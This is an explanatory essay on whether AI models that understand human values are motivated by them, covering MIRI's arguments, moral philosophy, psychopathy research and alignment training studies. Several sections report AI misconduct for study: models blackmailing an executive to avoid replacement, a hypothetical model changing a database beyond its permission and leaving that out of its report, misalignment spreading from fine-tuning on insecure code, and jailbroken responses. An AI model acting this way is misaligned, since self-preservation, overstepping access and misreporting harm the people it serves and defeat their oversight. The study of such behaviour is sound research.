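In 2013 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a machine could understand human values without acting on them. He was answering people who doubted that a clever machine would be dangerous. They thought a machine too stupid to understand "make people happy" would be too stupid to do much harm, and programmers could simply tell a cleverer one to make people happy. Bensinger replied that programmers have to give a machine its goals at the start, when they can't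 state their own values precisely and the machine understands very little. It may later work out exactly what they meant, but it will act on this knowledge only if its existing goals give it a reason to.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, offered an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, in the loose sense that this is why people enjoy it, but people who learn this do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent. They understand the process that made them and still want what they wanted before.

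He also discussed an old proposal to train one program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build a powerful machine that produces as many of them as possible. The machine would do best by manufacturing enormous numbers of cheap robots that imitate happiness. It need not have misunderstood anybody, because its goal never mentioned whether the smiling things were people. (The proposal's author, Bill Hibbard, has since acknowledged the flaw.)

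The argument has three steps:

1. A capable machine will form accurate beliefs about what people value, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal.
2. Learning what people value does not by itself change a machine's goals.
3. So a capable machine may know what people value and pursue something else.

The conclusion is only that this *may* happen. To show that it is likely, Bensinger and Soares also need the premise that developers will probably fail to give the machine the right goals. They support this premise by pointing out that human values are complicated, so a rough attempt to specify them will leave out something important.

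### What Barnett thought had changed

Ten years later, GPT-4 could give sensible answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He accepted that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values. But he thought they had also expected trouble with the separate task of producing an explicit function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is by human standards.

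His evidence included the stories they told. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had imagined someone who wishes for his mother to be far away from a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by hurling her out of it. Soares had compared AI to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron on Mickey Mouse's orders until the room floods. In both stories the instruction leaves out most of what the speaker wants. GPT-4 generally does what people mean, and it can explain why throwing someone out of a building is a bad way to rescue them.

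Barnett stressed that people can read these answers. A machine that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing, but developers could use the verdicts a model states, for example by having another system consult them. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the whole problem of alignment was easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligent machine would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said that MIRI had always meant getting human values into a machine's preferences, not its predictions. In his view, progress on prediction helps about as much as better ball bearings help someone who is building a perpetual motion machine. He took the stories about wishes to show that a great deal has to go into the preferences, so there are many ways to get them wrong. Soares likewise said he had always meant that it is hard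 to make a machine act for the sake of human values in particular.

The historical dispute is partly about words. Barnett found an old article, probably by Yudkowsky, that supports his reading. According to the article, a function that took a physical description of the world and returned its true value would probably solve the whole problem for a superintelligence. But that function would have to capture people's values in full, and GPT-4 offered something closer to an average person's judgement.

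A more interesting disagreement is whether average judgement is good enough. Suppose a model is badly wrong about one strange outcome in a million, which it rates as wonderful. People asking for everyday advice will almost never come across that outcome, but a powerful machine that searches all million for the highest score will pick it. Barnett thought MIRI's essays had asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make, while Soares doubted that GPT-4's answers were in a form that anyone could safely connect to such a search.

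They also disagreed about how useful readable answers are. One critic of Barnett pointed out that a very short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A defender replied that a built-in language model is far better than a stranger on the phone, because it can draw on everything the machine knows and advise on every decision. That is a real advantage, but the machine would still need some reason to ask honest questions and act on the replies.

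### How training reaches a machine's goals

Bensinger expected goals to be harder to get right than beliefs because reality, he wrote, "bites back" at false beliefs but not at bad preferences. A machine that is wrong about chemistry will make predictions that fail, and the same faulty reasoning will probably cause errors in economics too. But a machine that is indifferent to human welfare can be as good at both subjects as one that cares about it.

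A commenter objected that this depends on what developers penalise, and that if half of a model's training examples reward decent behaviour, training corrects cruelty the same way it corrects mistakes about chemistry. Bensinger replied with the example of a machine whose real goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which believes that behaving well in training will help it do so. That machine earns the same rewards as one that cares about people, so training does not favour either.

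The objection is correct that feedback can affect a machine's values, but as Bensinger rightly replies, the feedback responds to conduct, and two quite different motives can produce the same conduct.

Alex Turner, one of the founders of shard theory, asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely *predicted* human preferences and did not have them. Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. He thought the difficulty was making powerful systems care *robustly*, so that the caring extended correctly to new situations, held up when the machine became much more capable, and met no interference from its other concerns. He said he would be impressed by a model that users could not trick into abandoning its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. This seems a better way to put the issue, because people can test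 how a model behaves under pressure without first agreeing on what caring is.

Barnett and his critics agree that a machine could know what people value without caring about it, and that GPT-4's sensible answers do not show that it cares. MIRI's researchers also conceded that they had not expected such fluent language models so early.

Yudkowsky and Soares later argued that a little caring would not be enough either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines a machine that wants people to get what they want. If it granted every wish without safeguards, it would end humanity the first time someone wished for that. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic that machines with alien motives might still refuse chances to seize power, but calls relying on this extremely dangerous.

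### Whether a moral judgement motivates

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. *Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something separate, such as a general desire to do what is right.

Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with an example about voting. A woman plans to vote for one party until a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good person, her motivation will change along with her judgement, as internalists expect. Externalists have to explain the change by saying that she wanted all along to do whatever was right and has just discovered what that is. Smith thought this explanation made good people sound oddly fixated on rightness, when they really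 care about things like fairness and their friends.

Externalists can reply that a person may care about both. They also appeal to the *amoralist*, who agrees that stealing is wrong but doesn't mind doing it. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist is only reporting what other people call wrong. Many also limit their claim to people who are thinking clearly and not suffering from something like depression, so a depressed woman who knows that her friends matter but can't bring herself to call them is not a counterexample.

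Ordinary usage seems to favour the externalists. In a study published in 2002, Shaun Nichols asked students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% said that John really understood that it was wrong. This result shows how people use the word "understand", but a philosopher could still argue that they use it loosely.

Even if internalism is true, an engineer can't use it to find out whether a model is motivated not to lie. Internalism implies that a machine that judges lying to be wrong has this motivation. But a model that answers that lying is wrong may be making its own judgement, or it may be reporting what people would say, as the amoralist does. An internalist can tell which only by first finding out whether the model is motivated not to lie.

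### People who judge ordinarily and act badly

Psychopathy is a personality condition that involves shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and often impulsive or criminal behaviour. If psychopaths judge right and wrong much as other people do, they would be examples of people who know what is right without caring about it, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes.

Early evidence suggested that psychopaths' moral knowledge was impaired. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths in secure hospitals in England with ten other patients. Most people think that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. The psychopaths tended to treat both as wrong whatever the rules were. Blair suspected they were trying to show that they had reformed.

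In a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told each prisoner how many of the acts on a list people considered morally wrong even without a rule against them, so that he could not impress anyone by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores were no worse at picking out those acts, although some particular traits, and intelligence, affected how well they did. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima and colleagues had also found that psychopathic offenders judged a set of moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy volunteers did.

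That title overstates the evidence. Cima's team tested only 14 psychopaths. In Aharoni's test, prisoners judged which acts society considers wrong, so a prisoner could do well by learning about other people's values without holding any moral view himself. A meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) found that people with more psychopathic traits make somewhat unusual moral judgements, though the association was small. The diagnosis also relies partly on a history of bad behaviour, so researchers who study psychopaths have already selected people who act badly.

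Still, it is reasonable to conclude that someone can know well what others consider wrong and do it anyway. This applies less directly to machines, because a psychopath has ordinary human appetites for money, sex and status, and little concern for others to restrain those appetites. A machine might lack both the concern and the appetites.

### What language models know

In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models could predict ordinary moral judgements. In one example, a volunteer at a homeless shelter explains why he stopped giving Jenny extra food. It is reasonable to stop because she has found a job and rented a flat, but not because she has told him she is pregnant. The best model scored about 71% on the main test and less than 50% on a harder one, so models at that time clearly lacked some knowledge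 of human values.

*ValueDCG* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested separately whether a model could tell which value a text expressed ("know what") and whether it could explain why ("know why"). For the second test, the model had to justify the label, rewrite the text to express an opposite value, and rebut a different interpretation. As models got larger, the two abilities did not improve at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that models might be making up plausible explanations without understanding the values.

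Their method makes this hard to establish. They measured understanding by the gap between a model's "what" and "why" scores, so a model that scored 90% and 70% would look worse than one that scored 30% on both. They acknowledge that a small gap may mean a model is bad at both. They also gave each model the correct label before asking it to explain, so it could write a good explanation for an answer it would not have reached itself.

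By 2025, models could compete with professional advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues showed Americans replies to 50 dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, thoughtful and trustworthy than the columnist's. But giving good advice on such letters demonstrates only part of moral knowledge, because a letter usually makes clear what is at stake.

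*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with philosophers and with people who had no special training. It scored whether each could identify what mattered morally in a situation, weigh it, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when important information was missing. On standard examples, the models generally did better than the untrained people. When the researchers mixed the important details in with irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse. This looks like a lack of knowledge, or at least of skill. A model that overlooks the one sentence showing that a patient hasn't agreed to an operation will give bad advice even if it is well motivated.

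### Right answers for the right reasons

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral *performance* from moral *competence*. A model performs well if it gives morally acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep giving good answers when millions of people use it. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives the example of deciding who receives an organ transplant, which nobody should leave to a model just because its advice sounds plausible.

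Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training text without doing any, which they call the facsimile problem. Moral decisions also depend on many details, only some of which are moral. And people across the world disagree about morality, so a model that serves all of them can't simply match one group's answers.

To test for the facsimile problem, they recommend cases that are unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child. A sensible answer might address how the family will handle the man being both the child's grandfather and biological father. If the model instead labels this incest, it has probably matched the case to a familiar taboo that the case only superficially resembles.

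*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenges each step of a model's argument, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should fail when someone questions its particular inferences. Such tests are still unusual. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that most evaluations check whether models match human judgements. *Position* (2026) reports their finding that even evaluations that look at a model's reasons seldom test whether those reasons support its decision.

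Passing all these tests would show that a model can follow moral reasons, but not that it would act on them when it could gain by ignoring them, since a clever con artist could also pass. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore mentions a stronger sense of moral competence that includes motivation and concern for others, and says that current language models lack it.

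### Whether models have stable values at all

Unlike the genie, a language model may not have goals of its own. We need some reason to think it has values before we ask whether it acts on human values or on others.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that large models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, and checked whether the choices formed a consistent ranking. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, for example, is inconsistent. Larger models made fewer circular choices like this.

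The researchers then gave each outcome an average worth, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for some inconsistency. The chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. This formula described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. It also implied some ugly preferences. GPT-4o's choices suggested that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o could easily explain why most people think that lives count equally, so if the preference is real, it does not come from ignorance.

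In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell challenged this way of measuring values. They found that small changes in how they asked a question about values greatly changed models' answers. A model that agreed with a culture on some issues did not reliably agree with it on others, and telling a model to answer as a member of that culture had erratic effects. When they repeated the comparison of lives and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly did so.

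The two results are compatible, because a model may answer consistently while the question keeps the same form and differently when the form changes. People do this to some extent too, but a person who thinks that all lives count equally would at least protest at being made to choose by nationality. The forced choices are therefore better evidence that larger models are becoming more consistent than that GPT-4o secretly values some lives more than others, for which they are poor evidence. Consistency is a condition for having values, but it could also be a by-product of getting better at answering questions.

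### Values in everyday conversations

Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied the values Claude expresses when ordinary people use it. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), they collected 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement beyond stating facts. Another Claude model then identified 3,307 different values that the responses seemed to express.

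The most common values Claude expressed were ones such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the topic: Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and accuracy when they asked about disputed historical events. It strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of conversations, offered a different way of looking at things in 7%, and strongly resisted the user's values in 3%. A few responses expressed values such as dominance or amorality, which the researchers attributed to users who had tricked the model into ignoring its training.

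The study is good evidence that Claude can apply a great many values where they fit, which counts against the idea that models lack knowledge of human values. It is much weaker evidence about motivation. Developers had trained Claude to be helpful and professional, and a chatbot gives up nothing by talking about healthy boundaries. Kindness and professional skill look the same until kindness becomes inconvenient. The labels also came from a Claude model, which might describe Claude's answers too favorably.

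Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra compared models' stated values with their choices more directly in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked models how much they agreed with various values, including many from Schwartz's survey, and then had them choose between actions that expressed or opposed those values. The choices often failed to match the stated values. That could mean the models' values did not motivate them, but given what Khan and colleagues found, it could also mean the models' answers to the two kinds of question were unrelated.

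### Blackmail at five o'clock

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), another team at Anthropic, led by Aengus Lynch, deliberately put a model in a situation where behaving well could get in the way of its goal. The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The model could send emails without anyone's approval.

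The team tested 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but went ahead because of the stakes. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

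This comes closer to the genie than any other evidence here. The models that wrote down the moral objection clearly had the relevant knowledge and acted against it anyway. But they may still have had some motivation to behave decently. People who believe that lying is wrong sometimes lie to keep their jobs, and we usually say that fear outweighed their honesty. The model practically never resorted to blackmail when the emails contained neither a threat to replace it nor a conflict between its goals and the company's.

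The model might also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, rather than lacking knowledge or motivation. The emails contain a secret, a deadline and a villain, and a model that has read thousands of thrillers may have written what usually happens next in one. Lynch and colleagues examined this possibility by sorting Claude Opus 4's runs according to what the model wrote about its situation. It chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 7% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it treated the scenario as having no real consequences. But it could still have been continuing a thriller, since characters in thrillers also believe that the events are real.

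The models in these tests are now old. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such blackmail in actual use, and training has since greatly reduced this behaviour in newer Claude models.

### A model that exceeds its permission

Misconduct on ordinary technical work can be harder to interpret than blackmail. Suppose a company asks a model to repair one database and it changes a second. The model may not have known that its permission covered only the first. It may have known the limit but given priority to finishing the repair. Or the instructions may have been so vague that a conscientious engineer would have done the same.

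Deception is harder to attribute to ignorance. If the model hid the change to the second database, some part of it presumably represented that people would object. Even then, it need not have had a hidden goal, because training that rewards reports of success can teach a model to omit unfavorable details. To find out which explanation was right, investigators could state the limit more clearly and test whether the model kept to it, then test whether it still did when the limit made the task harder to finish.

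## Whether examples, rewards or explanations pass values on to a model

Suppose the investigators establish that the model changed the second database knowing it had no permission, and left the change out of its report. Its developers now want a more honest model, and they can try three methods that parents also use with children. They can give it examples of honest reports to imitate, let it write its own reports and reward the honest ones, or train it on text that explains why the people who rely on a report need to know about such a change.

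Examples, rewards and explanations are less distinct in a machine than they sound. When developers fine-tune a model on an example, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce that text. The algorithm does the same with an explanation. Training on an essay about honesty makes the model better at predicting essays of that kind, but the model doesn't think the essay over and agree with it, so researchers have to check whether its conduct has changed too. With rewards, the model writes the text itself, and the algorithm makes that text more likely if it scored well and less likely if it scored badly.

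Developers often combine explanations, examples and rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained a model on invented documents about the rules in a constitution. The paper then collected answers written with the constitution in view, kept those consistent with it, and trained the model on them without showing it the constitution. Finally, another model judged new answers against the constitution, and its verdicts served as the reward.

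### Learning from people's ratings

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

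P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The method treats raters as noisily rational, like the woman choosing between coffee and tea. If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that a rater prefers A is again about 73%. Each time a rater prefers A, training raises A's score relative to B's, and raises it more if the reward model had scored B higher.

The language model then writes new answers and receives the reward model's scores as its reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from its earlier way of answering, since the model might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the size of the penalty.

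Suppose the furniture shop's model can give only two answers to the customer waiting for her sofa. It has a 10% chance of giving the frank answer, that the ship is late, and a 90% chance of answering that most sofas arrive within a week. The reward model scores the frank answer 2 points higher. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of the frank answer by exp(2/β).

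| Size of the penalty (β) | Chance of the frank answer before | Chance of the frank answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 86% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 10% | 23% |

With a large penalty, what the model learned before anybody rated it still largely determines what it says.

A rating also leaves out the rater's reason. Someone who picked the frank answer may care about honesty, or may just have liked that it was shorter. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them, and a comparison can't show that both answers were bad. Raters can only judge by what they know, so one who doesn't know about the ship may well prefer the reassuring answer. A probability of 73% could mean that every rater slightly prefers A, or that most strongly prefer it while the rest strongly dislike it.

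### When a model's opinions form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when during training models come to express particular opinions. They repeatedly asked four small open models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They treated a model's average stance on a topic as its value, so they measured what models say, which may not match what models do.

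Fine-tuning on examples changed the models' stances a great deal, and quickly. One model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration within the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the leanings of the examples. Across the topics, 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Yet the people who compiled these collections mainly wanted models to follow instructions, not to hold particular views.

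Training on ratings afterwards usually had less effect, mostly because the preferred and rejected answers in two widely used collections tended to take the same side and differ only in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, a method that learns directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, shifted the stances considerably, though only part of the way when the pairs contradicted what fine-tuning had taught. The method with a reward model and a penalty still barely changed them. A smaller penalty allowed more change, as expected from the formula.

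The paper's conclusion that ratings rarely realign a model's values is a little too strong. On climate change, one method using ordinary ratings moved a model 27 points towards support, more than Alpaca had moved the other model on immigration. But the general pattern has some support in much more capable systems. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compared released Gemini models with versions trained only by pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, and found that the two behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, do not claim that this holds for other developers' models.

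### How a narrow lesson spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of open questions about other subjects, and it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. For instance, it said that AI should enslave human beings, and it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did this.

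In a second version, the assistant supplied the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. This time the bad behaviour hardly spread, so a habit of writing bad code can't fully explain the first result. An assistant that plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike one that helps a teacher. The effect of the training seems to have depended on this difference in purpose, even though no example explained it.

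*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes the internal structures that keep a model's behaviour aligned. On that account, the model loses these structures rather than acquiring bad values. But erosion alone doesn't explain why training on the same code did so little damage when the user had an innocent reason for wanting it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, argue that fine-tuning produces general misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject.

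If a bad lesson can spread this far, a good one might too.

### A constitution that gives reasons

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have. They wrote it mainly for Claude to read. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. They also worry about what a model learns from following a rule where it makes no sense. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this does the person no good. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave that way in other situations.

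Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. When it published the new one, Anthropic said that models need to understand *why* people want them to behave in certain ways to handle new situations well. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will understand its situation so thoroughly that it could work out most of the rules itself. This is close to the view that values are reasons. But they also want Claude to have "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the practical wisdom to apply it, which is closer to Aristotle's view.

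Askell and colleagues do not always rely on reasons. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions. It also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even if Claude is confident that doing so would be right. They explain that training is imperfect and might have given Claude bad values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. This supports a commitment that further arguments should not be able to dislodge, which makes it more like a taboo than like one value among many.

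A model can know such a document without following it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values before Anthropic had published it. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. Reciting the document is weak evidence that the model holds those values, just as the seven-year-old's ability to repeat that lying is wrong is weak evidence of honesty.

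### Good conduct with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons make a difference. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, started from the company's earlier finding that Claude models would sometimes resort to blackmail in invented workplaces. Most of their experiments on this question used Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

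The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios, each with a tempting way to cheat, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not cheat. This reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Choosing transcripts by their scores from the reward model that Anthropic used at the time worked even worse, apparently because its scores were a poor measure of good conduct in these situations.

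The researchers then had the model write its answers with an extra instruction that told it, for example, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why it would not cheat. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%.

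Finally, they tried examples in which the model faced no temptation. Instead, the model advises a *user* who has a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. The model goes through what she should consider and says that the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

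The sizes in the table are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of the training set | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the test | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with reasoning and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
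| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on a set of near-test examples 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on near-test scenarios on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

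In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. The bottom row shows that the advice barely helped without this step, so the advice format alone was not enough.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support this, but the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instruction led the model to say more about ethics, and it also pushed the model towards openness, following rules and deferring to people. Any of these could have helped. The amount of training text probably wasn't responsible, because the researchers got similar results when they cut every training set to 8,000 transcripts. A useful test would be to train another model on answers that have the same length and tone and reach the same decisions, but give bad or irrelevant reasons.

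The advice was also closer to the test than it seems. To produce the dilemmas, the researchers gave Claude a summary of their concern, that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. A model that has often advised people to respect oversight is partly prepared for an email saying that it will be replaced at five o'clock. Even so, it had to apply its advice for others to itself, which people often fail to do.

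### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came mostly from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model was acting on its own with an email account, it relied on what it had learned about AI from the internet, including a lot of science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

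They therefore tried to change those expectations. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and so on, as they might appear in a world where people discussed its constitution. They added stories about AI systems that behave well, with narration of the character's thoughts as it sets a boundary or stays calm in a difficult conversation. The stories were not about blackmail. The researchers trained models on this material first and then on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large collection of documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate was higher than 22% because these models had had much less safety training, and because the figure covers blackmail alone.)

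Models also learned the constitution better from documents than from chats. When the researchers turned each document into a question and an answer, models remembered less of it and made up more. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents and use chats to learn how the assistant talks. A chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up.

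The researchers worried that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. But models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open questions and resorted to blackmail less often. This is encouraging, although these models had generally also trained on more text, which could explain all three results.

However, after this training, models gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked "what do you think" or "what does Claude think". The gap remained when training included good examples of the assistant discussing its values, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed it too. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully taken on Claude's character. In this report's terms, the model may have learned about Claude's values without acquiring all of them. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's answers, so part of the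 gap may be due to the phrasing of the questions.

The gains lasted through further training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better were still better at the end. However, this reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim their methods would protect a model whose rewards encouraged cheating.

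Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in these tests. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the test, so its perfect score means less than later models' scores.

Anthropic designed the training, the tests and the constitution, and a Claude model wrote most of the data. The experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models and only three invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge most of this and say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats.

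### What other researchers found

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents describing Gemini's good traits and on single exchanges in which the model gave advice that showed those traits. It then tested the model in quite different situations. In one, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to endorse the client's delusions. Another was based on the blackmail scenario.

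The advice examples improved the results on all four tests, sometimes only mildly. The documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. The work was informal, and the team did not compare examples with and without reasons, so it supports Anthropic's method more than Anthropic's explanation of why the method works. The work is still useful because a competitor got similar results from a different model.

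Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared training on documents with training on chat-style examples as ways to teach a model compassion towards animals. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the model trained on examples scored 40%. The researchers wrote the test themselves, and it does not measure conduct.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary internet text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this rate to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text,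 lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%.

The researchers had written the documents to match these situations. But on questions they had written no documents for, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference. All the models then went through the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. After that, the model trained on documents about good AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the tests only had the models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting.

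For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on documents from Tice's collection about AI systems that behave well, another on documents from it about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions like Tice's, the first version did best and the second did worst, as expected, though the differences were smaller than in Tice's work. In realistic conversations, the first two versions did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks that involved using tools, the three versions showed no clear difference on average.

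Both teams used more than 300 million tokens of text, so the amount doesn't explain the disagreement with Anthropic. But Anthropic's documents discussed a whole constitution from many angles, while Tice's mostly described an AI system choosing between two actions and its reason for rejecting the other one. Anthropic also tested whether the effect survived training for harmlessness, whereas OpenAI followed the documents with training on mathematics and code. And in OpenAI's own version of the blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about good AI did behave better than the one trained on documents about bad AI. The results suggest that stories about well-behaved machines can help, but that their effect depends heavily on what they contain and what training comes next.

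### A reason, a character or a habit

A model that improves after this kind of training may have learned a reason, such as that people can't correct a machine that deceives them. It may instead have learned to play an honest character called Claude, or picked up a habit that happens to cover more situations than usual.

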